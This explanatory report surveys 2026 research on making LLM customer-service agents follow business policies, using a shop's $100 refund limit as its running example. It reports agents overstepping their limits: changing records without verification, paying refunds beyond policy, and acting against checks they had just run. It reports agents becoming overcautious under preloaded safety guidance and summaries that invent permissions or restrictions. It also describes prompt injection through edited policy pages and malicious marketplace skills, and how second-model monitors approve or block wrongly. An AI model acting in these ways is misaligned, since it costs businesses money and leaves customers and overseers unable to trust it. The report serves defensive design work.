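*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) compared three agent designs on the 97 tasks of τ-Knowledge, the simulated bank.

The plain agent had only the benchmark's standard instructions. Another agent also had three procedure files in its system prompt, about 4,600 tokens in total, on how to run a conversation, how to search the documents, and what each banking operation requires. Lim and colleagues call these skills, but the files were always loaded. For the staged agent, a program divided the conversation into stages, such as triage, verification and execution, and gave the model only the tools for the current stage.

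Each design ran with five models. In one condition the prompt contained the documents the task needed, and in the other the agent had to search for them. The table shows the share of tasks solved, with one attempt per task.

| Model | Documents supplied: plain | With files | Staged | Agent searches: plain | With files | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 46.2% | 48.4% | 20.0% | 21.1% | 20.0% | 7.5% |
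| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 52.7% | 49.5% | 38.8% | 14.7% | 18.9% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.1% | 28.1% | 14.7% | 5.2% | 10.4% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 20.8% | 17.7% | 18.8% | 7.3% | 14.6% | 9.4% |

Having to search lowered success far more than the procedure files changed it. Across all ten combinations, the files made no overall difference. Of the tasks that only one agent solved, the agent with files solved 73 and the plain agent solved 71.

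But the files helped more when retrieval was poor. Agents with the files won 42.4% of disputed tasks when the prompt contained the right documents (36 of 85) and 62.7% when they had to search (37 of 59). The difference between the two rates is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016), although neither rate is clearly different from 50%. Lim and colleagues conclude that the files substitute for information the search misses. An agent that already has the right documents gains little from a second account of the procedure, and the extra text may distract it. Real agents usually have to search, which favours keeping a short statement of procedure always loaded, though the study tried only one search method.

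In all ten combinations, the files also made agents fill in the details of their actions correctly more often. This rarely turned a failed task into a successful one, because a typical task needs about eight correct changes to the bank's records.

The staged agent was supposed to guarantee that the customer's identity was verified before any records changed. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro and the documents supplied, the plain agent broke this rule in 4.3% of tasks and the staged agent in 4.4%. The program checked identity only when the conversation entered the execution stage. If the program misjudged the stage, the model could change records from another stage without triggering the check. The shop would have the same problem if its harness required approval only in conversations it classified as refunds, and it classified the one about the cracked grinder as a complaint.

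Lim and colleagues then moved the same check to the tools, so that any attempt to change records before verification returned a request to verify. None of the 467 changes went through unverified. Any correctly written check would guarantee that, so it is more informative that the check did not lower the agent's success rate. The agent solved 49.0% of tasks, compared with 46.2% for the plain agent and 20.0% for the staged one. The cost per task rose from about 0.9 to 2.2 cents. The test covered one model, which was given the right documents.

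Text alone also reduced violations but didn't eliminate them. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed records without verification in 41.7% of tasks when it had the documents but no procedure files, and in 15.6% with the files. Violation rates also depend on the simulated customer. Qwen3.5-Flash broke the rule in 32.0% of tasks with one and 10.4% with another, so an operator can't assume a published rate will hold for its own customers.

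### Tools that refuse

Many business tools carry out any well-formed request, whatever the policy says. On 50 airline tasks, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures left a wrong record in the database without any error message. They put four small programs in front of the tools, each a function

g(tool, arguments, database) → allow or reject

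The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many attempts gave almost the same gain. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this test was not repeated. The programs added little in a retail test where the tools already enforced the rules.

Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's gain came from one program, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. All 161 of its rejections were correct, but only 5% of another program's were, so an operator needs to audit each check separately.

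For the shop, the refund tool could refuse a request if

earlier refunds on the order + this refund > $100, and no approval is on record

Counting earlier refunds prevents the agent from splitting a $140 refund into $100 and $40. The approval must come from the supervisor's own system, because a customer can falsely claim to have it. The shop needs the same check on any other tool that gives customers money, such as one that issues store credit.

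The refusal can include the limit and instructions for requesting approval, so the agent receives the rule when it needs it. The shop can change the limit to $50 by editing one number.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with a $500 refund limit and a customer who wanted $1,200. The correct response was to pay nothing and pass the request to a human. Agents with unrestricted tools issued a refund in 54 of 60 runs. When software enforced the limit, no refund exceeded $500, but in nine of 60 runs the agent paid $500 even though the customer hadn't agreed to accept the smaller amount. The agent tried to exceed the limit in only one run, so the software rarely had to enforce it. The agent's role instructions, which stated the limit, may explain more of the improvement.

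In another test, the policy allowed a refund only after the customer had declined two other offers. Agents issued the refund too early in 5 to 18 of 30 runs, depending on how they received their tools and instructions. When software enforced the order, they never did. Stettler and colleagues sell the product they tested and used a simulated version of it, but a generic check without the product also prevented all early refunds.

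Someone has to turn the written policy into these checks, and a language model can't be trusted to do it unaided. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found that 37% of the airline rules a model extracted had structural faults. One rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action, which blocked the lookup tools it needed for authentication. After automatic screening repaired or removed faulty rules, the remaining checks cut violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of the agent's changes to airline records, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail.

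A check that works as designed can still block legitimate actions. In a banking test, Yu and colleagues' rule allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before. The rule kept money from attackers but also blocked payment of a genuine bill, because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill.

Some developers also prove that their checks are correct. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a checker with a computer-checked proof that it enforces its formal rules exactly. Agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the checker and none with it. The proof can't show that the formal rules match what the company meant.

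### A second model that reads the conversation

Some conditions aren't recorded in any database. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, sorted the 43 requirements in a simulated airline's policy and found that 29 depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups. According to their catalogue, ten of these need only records that a program could fetch itself. The other 19 depend on what someone said, such as whether the customer agreed to a booking after seeing all its details.

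PolicyGuard sends every proposed change to a second model, along with the full conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool involved. The second model either approves the change or blocks it with a short message about what is missing. The table gives pass^4, the share of 50 airline tasks that the agent solved in all four attempts. The code checks come from ToolGuard, an earlier system.

| Agent | No check | Code checks | PolicyGuard |
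|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The 12-point gains for GPT-5.4 and Gemini amount to six tasks each, all ones where the agent should refuse a request. PolicyGuard didn't help these agents complete more of the changes the policy allowed. On the larger retail and telecom sets, it added only about one point.

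ToolGuard lowered the score for two of the agents because it blocked 71–79% of attempted changes, including many legitimate ones. Reddy and colleagues had better results with code because they enforced a few rules that could be checked against the database.

The separate check helped more than self-review. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own actions with the same policy and checklist, pass^4 rose only to 50%. The second model also needed access to the conversation. In a simpler version without the checklist, none of 104 attempts at permitted changes succeeded when the second model couldn't see the conversation, compared with 26% when it could read everything.

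The second model sometimes approves actions it should block and blocks actions it should approve. It accepted an agent's claim that a $200 gift card covered a $192 charge, and only the booking system's check stopped the payment. It also blocked a change because the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" instead of just "yes". When simulated customers insisted that a supervisor had already approved their request, agents with PolicyGuard handled 21 of the 24 refusal tasks correctly every time, compared with 18 for agents without PolicyGuard. Without that pressure, agents with PolicyGuard handled all 24 correctly every time.

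For the shop, false blocks could outnumber the mistakes that the check prevents. Suppose the agent mishandles 95 of 1,000 large refund requests and the second model catches 95% of those mistakes, or about 90. If it also wrongly blocks 2% of 9,000 small refunds, 180 customers have to wait. Code that compares two numbers makes neither kind of error, so the shop should use code to check the amount and keep the second model for conditions such as whether the customer agreed to a replacement instead.

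PolicyGuard added 13 to 45 seconds and roughly one cent to each task. Using a smaller model for the checks removed nearly all of the delay for GPT-5.4 but halved the 12-point gain. Yu and colleagues' checks in code take microseconds.

PolicyGuard also checks only tool calls. If the shop's agent writes "your $140 refund is approved" without calling the refund tool, nothing stops the message. Such promises can be costly. Stettler and colleagues mention a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares.

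### Steps that the agent leaves out

A check on actions can't catch an agent that does too little. Suppose the shop's agent tells the customer that no refund over $100 is possible and never asks a supervisor. It has broken the policy without making a tool call that software could block.

The PolicyGuard team addressed this in a second system, which Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, built around a map of the whole procedure. Each time the customer writes, a second model works out which steps the conversation has completed, and software records the position. The harness then inserts a message telling the agent what to do next. These are the pass^4 results for GPT-5.4:

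| Tasks | No check | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The average over the three sets rose from 42% to 62%, but most of the gain came from telecom, where the agent talks customers through repairs to their own phones. More than half of the telecom requirements depend on the order of steps, compared with about 5% for the airline and 4% for retail. In many of the steps, the agent takes no action that PolicyGuard could inspect. The retail differences, and the airline difference between the two systems, could be due to chance.

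Kang and colleagues also tested the agent with the same map in its prompt and no second model. On 40 telecom tasks, pass^4 was 25.0% with no map, 32.5% with the map in the prompt, and 67.5% with the full system. A second model that tracked progress using only the ordinary policy text reached 35.0%. Always loading the map gave only a small part of the benefit for a long procedure, as did tracking progress without a map.

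The extra work cost $0.34 to $0.56 per task and made tasks take more than five times as long. An average retail task went from 35 seconds to 194. PolicyGuide also blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that immediately repeats the request can still make the change. The shop would therefore still need its check in the refund tool.

### A rule about manner

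"Be considerate to grieving customers" is much harder to enforce, because software has no amount or record to check that would show whether a reply is considerate. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audits an agent that led people through reflection exercises. The agent followed only rules that someone could grade, and none of the rules about manner. It was instructed not to be overly agreeable, but it praised or validated the user in about a third of its turns. It also broke a rule that was easy to grade, asking several questions in about 40% of its turns when the rule allowed one.

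The shop's harness could insert the rule when a customer mentions a death. A search for the word "died" would also pick up "my grinder died after a week" and would miss a customer who writes that their late mother's order is no longer needed. A small model could classify these messages better, though not perfectly.

Tools can enforce only the concrete parts of the rule. The shop could block promotional emails to an account that staff have marked as bereaved, or require a human to handle any dispute over a dead customer's order. These checks would help, but they wouldn't affect the tone of a reply.

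A second model could check each draft before the customer sees it. Zhou and colleagues' system does this for rules that need judgement, and returns a failing draft to the agent for revision. It activates a check only if the checking model correctly labels invented examples, some that follow the rule and some that break it. Otherwise, the rule stays in the agent's context as guidance. The shop could write its own examples from past replies to bereaved customers. Checking every reply would slow every conversation, so the shop would probably run the check only in conversations the harness had already flagged.

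## Does a looked-up rule carry the same authority as one in the system prompt?

By default, a looked-up rule carries less authority than one in the system prompt. Developers train models to weigh an instruction by who sent it, and text that a tool returns ranks lowest. The shop's $100 limit has the operator's authority in the system prompt, but may have none when the agent reads it in a document.

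### Who can give an agent instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's safety specification, ranks instructions in six levels. When two conflict, the model should follow the higher one.

| Level | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Parts of the Model Spec that nobody can override | No help with building weapons |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or a message it adds | Different rules for younger users |
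| Developer | The business that builds on OpenAI's model | The shop's $100 limit, in its system prompt |
| User | The person talking to the model | "Please refund my grinder" |
| Guideline | Defaults that the context can change | The usual tone of a reply |
| No authority | Tool outputs, quoted text, attached files, the model's own earlier messages | The shop's $100 limit, in a document the agent opens |

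OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages, so the shop's system prompt has developer-level authority. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* list no change to this order of authority.

Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* names Anthropic, operators and users as the three parties Claude works for. Claude generally trusts them in that order, though operators can't remove certain protections for users. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information rather than commands.

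OpenAI lets a model treat some looked-up instructions as having the user's authority. For example, a user who asks a coding agent to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's AGENTS.md file, so the model may follow that file as if the user had written it. OpenAI tells the model to consider where the text came from. An AGENTS.md file in the current project deserves more trust than a stray file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. If the user might want the model to follow an instruction in a tool's output, but following it could cause serious side effects, the model should ask first.

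### Why an agent may doubt a genuine policy

This ranking creates a difficulty for any operator that relies on looked-up rules:

1. Almost anyone may have written the text that a tool returns, including someone who wants to misuse the agent.
2. Developers therefore train models not to take orders from such text.
3. When the agent fetches the shop's real refund policy, it arrives as the output of a tool, just as a forged policy would.
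4. An agent that judges by form alone has no more reason to obey the real policy than the forged one.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives a definition that makes the problem precise. Each instruction inherits the authority of the message that contains it, and the instructions a model should follow are

active = all instructions − those that conflict with an instruction of higher authority

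Suppose an agent needs approval for refunds over $100, and a customer writes "refund my $140 now". If the limit is in the system prompt, it outranks the customer's request, and the agent should ask for approval. If the limit is in a tool's output, the customer's request outranks it, and an agent that applied this ranking literally would pay the refund.

A sensible agent that treats a looked-up document as information would still take it into account, because a document titled "Refund policy" is good evidence of what the shop wants. OpenAI tells models to respect the intent behind higher-ranking instructions as well as their wording, and no shop intends to let customers set their own refunds. But the agent then has to infer how much authority the rule has, and may infer too much or too little.

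### Naming the source in the system prompt

The operator can give a looked-up rule authority in advance. The shop's system prompt could instruct the model, "Before any refund, call the refund-policy tool and follow what it returns." The Model Spec explicitly lets a higher-ranking instruction delegate authority like this, and the delegation can be partial. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells the model to follow a customer's saved preferences on style and ignore anything in them that affects substance. The preferences ask for a thank-you at the end of each reply and free shipping on demand, so the model should include the thank-you but refuse the free shipping.

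Two further tests by Stettler and colleagues suggest that naming the source usually works. Both used their policy that allows a refund only after the customer has declined two other offers. The instructions told each agent to consult the policy, which came as a tool's output, and agents fetched it in 179 of 180 runs. In half of the runs, the customer turned down the first offer and demanded a refund. Agents withheld the refund in 85 of those 90 runs, so they evidently didn't treat the customer's demand as outranking the document.

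The agents followed the whole policy less well, in 30% to 73% of runs depending on the set-up. In the simpler of the two tests, their main fault was describing an offer to the customer without calling the tool that records it, which doesn't look like distrust. Stettler and colleagues didn't test the same policy in a system prompt, so we don't know how much authority the text lost by arriving through a tool.

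Once the system prompt names a source, anyone who can edit that source can instruct the agent. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks the model to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has changed the page to tell staff to turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator access. The model should notice that this is odd and ask the user to confirm. But if someone changes the shop's refund limit from $100 to $1,000, the page still looks like an ordinary policy, so the model has no reason to ask.

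The protection has to come from outside the model. The shop can restrict who may edit the policy and require a second person to review changes. It can also give the agent a tool that returns only that document, instead of a general search that might also return customers' emails. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and a capability that becomes dangerous when misused. Edit permissions make it harder to influence the agent through the policy, and a cap in the refund tool limits the harm if an attacker succeeds.

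### How well models keep to the order

OpenAI tests its models with short conversations. In one, the developer allows one haiku per response and the user asks for three. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) ran 2,323 conflicts of this general kind on 32 model configurations, five times each. In some, the user asked for something the system prompt ruled out. In others, a tool's output contained an instruction the user hadn't given. The table shows how often the model followed the higher-ranking source. The last two columns split the tool conflicts by whether the system prompt warned the model about tool outputs.

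| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool output | Tool output, no warning | Tool output, detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 80.4% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8% | 89.3% | 81.4% | 95.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 56.0% | 75.1% |
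| Qwen3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% | 63.4% | 76.2% |

Models quickly got better at resisting instructions in tool outputs. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, followed them in about one case in ten, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, in about one in 35. Newer models have since replaced both. Open-weight models were much worse at resisting them than closed ones, scoring 55.5% compared with 79.3%.

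Among the system prompt rules tested, the refund limit is most like a restriction on what the agent may enter when it calls a tool. Models followed such restrictions 91.5% of the time when a user pushed against them. They did worst with a ban on using any tools, which they followed 53.2% of the time. When the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, average compliance on a matched set of cases rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. The shop could similarly add that the refund limit applies whatever the customer says.

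The benchmark's results for tool outputs are harder to apply to looked-up rules, because the model should ignore every conflicting instruction in those outputs. A model that never followed any fetched instruction, including its operator's real policy, would lose no points. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier security tests for this reason in *AgentDyn*, and include helpful third-party instructions in their 60 tasks. The warning that raised Grok's score by 58 points might also make a model less likely to follow the shop's refund policy, so an operator using such a warning should exempt its own documents by name.

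Agents also give in to messages that nobody planted. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests agents on long company policies, reports that agents often followed a plausible request from inside the working environment instead of the policy, even though the sender lacked the authority the policy required. The agents had found the handbook and quoted from it. Often they ran the check a rule required and then acted against its result. In the shop, such an agent would look up who approved a $140 refund, find that it was a warehouse trainee, and pay the refund anyway.

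### Skills that strangers wrote

An agent that trusts fetched text too readily is dangerous, because many skills come from public marketplaces. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) collected 263 real skills that could lead an agent to do harm, such as leaking data or widening its own permissions. Of these, 139 were plainly malicious, and the other 124 were dangerous unless the user had clearly authorised what they did. The researchers paired each skill with an ordinary, harmless request in an isolated test environment.

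The system prompt told every agent to put the user's goals above the skill's instructions and to remember that the user might not know of hidden risks. Even so, agents took an unsafe action in 17% of cases with the safest combination of model and harness (Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code) and in 53% with the least safe (Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI).

Agents took unsafe actions more often when the danger depended on context, at an average rate of 35.6% compared with 22.0% for the plainly malicious skills. A refund policy with an altered limit would be one of the harder cases, since the only thing wrong with it is that the shop didn't write it. In 8% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed a danger but took the unsafe action anyway, or warned only afterwards.

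Liu and colleagues also wrote a protective skill that explained these risks. They compared loading it in advance with leaving it for the agent to open. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent took an unsafe action.

| Model | No protective skill | Agent may open it | Loaded in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 43% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 39% | 35% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% | 30% | 14% |
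| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 16% | 7% |

On average, the optional skill prevented three unsafe actions per hundred cases and the preloaded one prevented sixteen. An agent opens guidance about risks only if it already suspects one, and by then it needs the guidance less. But preloading also made agents too cautious. On 40 harmless skills, they wrongly objected 22.5% of the time, compared with 1.9% when the protective skill was optional. The measured gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues based the protective skill on the same list of risks they used to build the test.

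### Safety rules written inside a skill

An agent can accept a skill's authority and still break a safety rule written there as prose. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 402 skills from the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Their software generated ordinary user requests, ran them, and recorded each run as a graph of events. It expressed each safety rule as a path that the graph must not contain. For example, "ask before deleting" rules out any path from the user's request to a deletion with no confirmation in between.

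Li and colleagues found violations in 120 of the skills (29.9%). The software was searching for requests that would cause violations, so this is the share of skills with at least one breakable rule, not the share of ordinary requests that break one. The researchers sort the causes into three classes.

In the first, the rule has no clear meaning for an agent. A skill for managing documents required the user's explicit confirmation "in interactive mode" before deleting anything. When asked to delete a document, the agent decided it wasn't in interactive mode and deleted the document without asking. Another model had rated this skill's safety rules as clear and well written.

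In the second, the skill describes a safeguard that the software doesn't have. The publishing instructions in the same skill used a command with a confirmation step, but the command didn't exist. The agent found another way to publish, without a confirmation step.

In the third, each action is allowed but the combination is unsafe. For example, an agent might give an outside collaborator edit access to a document and then publish it, so the collaborator's later changes become public immediately.

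None of these failures comes from doubt about who wrote the rule, so moving it into the system prompt wouldn't fix them. An agent with no way to reach a supervisor can't follow "Check with a supervisor before paying" wherever the rule appears.

### When two copies of a rule disagree

Suppose the shop's system prompt gives the limit as $100 and the policy document gives it as $150. If the system prompt doesn't mention the document, the $100 limit applies under OpenAI's order. If the system prompt includes an instruction to follow the document, the operator has in effect given two conflicting instructions. Under OpenAI's rule for conflicts at the same level, a later message replaces an earlier one. Fetched text always arrives after the system prompt, so the $150 limit would apply.

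That is the right result only if the document is current. An agent might open this year's policy and then come across last year's. It can't tell which is newer from the order in which it read them, so every copy needs a date or version in its text. The shop can avoid most of the problem by stating the number in one place and having everything else refer to it.

When the agent can't tell which copy is valid, it should follow the stricter one and ask. A customer with a $120 claim then waits for a supervisor, but that delay is easier to put right than a wrong payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly proposes that software should prevent agents from taking consequential actions on their own in response to instructions in retrieved content. Under that rule, a retrieved document could stop the shop's agent from paying but could never be sufficient reason to pay.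 A forged document could still delay legitimate refunds, but the shop would soon hear about that from its customers.

Agents also create inaccurate copies themselves. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) checked agents' summaries of their own work for rules that weren't in the source. Invented restrictions appeared in 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b. Invented permissions appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because readers checked only the summaries that software had flagged. Most of the invented permissions in one set extended the approval for deleting one record to other records, or described a pending request as approved. In the shop, "the supervisor approved the refund for customer 41" could become "the supervisor approved the refunds". After compaction, the agent may no longer have the original to check the summary against.

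OpenAI tells its models to follow the version of the Model Spec they were trained on and to ignore "any previous, later, or alternative versions". If a model obeyed any document presented as a newer specification, anyone could change its rules by writing one. Under this instruction, OpenAI can't update a model's root-level rules by publishing a new text for it to look up. It has to retrain the model or make the change through its own system-level messages, which carry authority.

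### What a log can show

The harness can record exactly what the model received at each step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends recording, with every decision, the source of the instruction, the documents the agent retrieved, the model version, the permission that allowed the action, and the time. Stettler and colleagues sell a product whose log shows which sets of instructions the agent loaded and when.

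If the shop's agent pays $140 without approval at 14:20, such a log might show that the agent opened version 3 of the refund policy at 13:02 and that compaction removed it at 14:05. The shop would then know to reinsert the policy after compaction. If the policy was still in the context at 14:20, the shop should review the policy's wording or add a check to the payment tool. The log can't show whether the agent took the policy into account, since the agents that quoted their handbook then broke it.

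For a trained-in norm, the only comparable entry is the model's version number. The operator can look up what the developer meant that version to do, but OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec and that the public text may leave out some details. The model's reasoning might mention the norm it is applying, but OpenAI shows operators at most a summary of that reasoning. As with a trained-in rulebook, the operator's remaining option is to test what the agent does.
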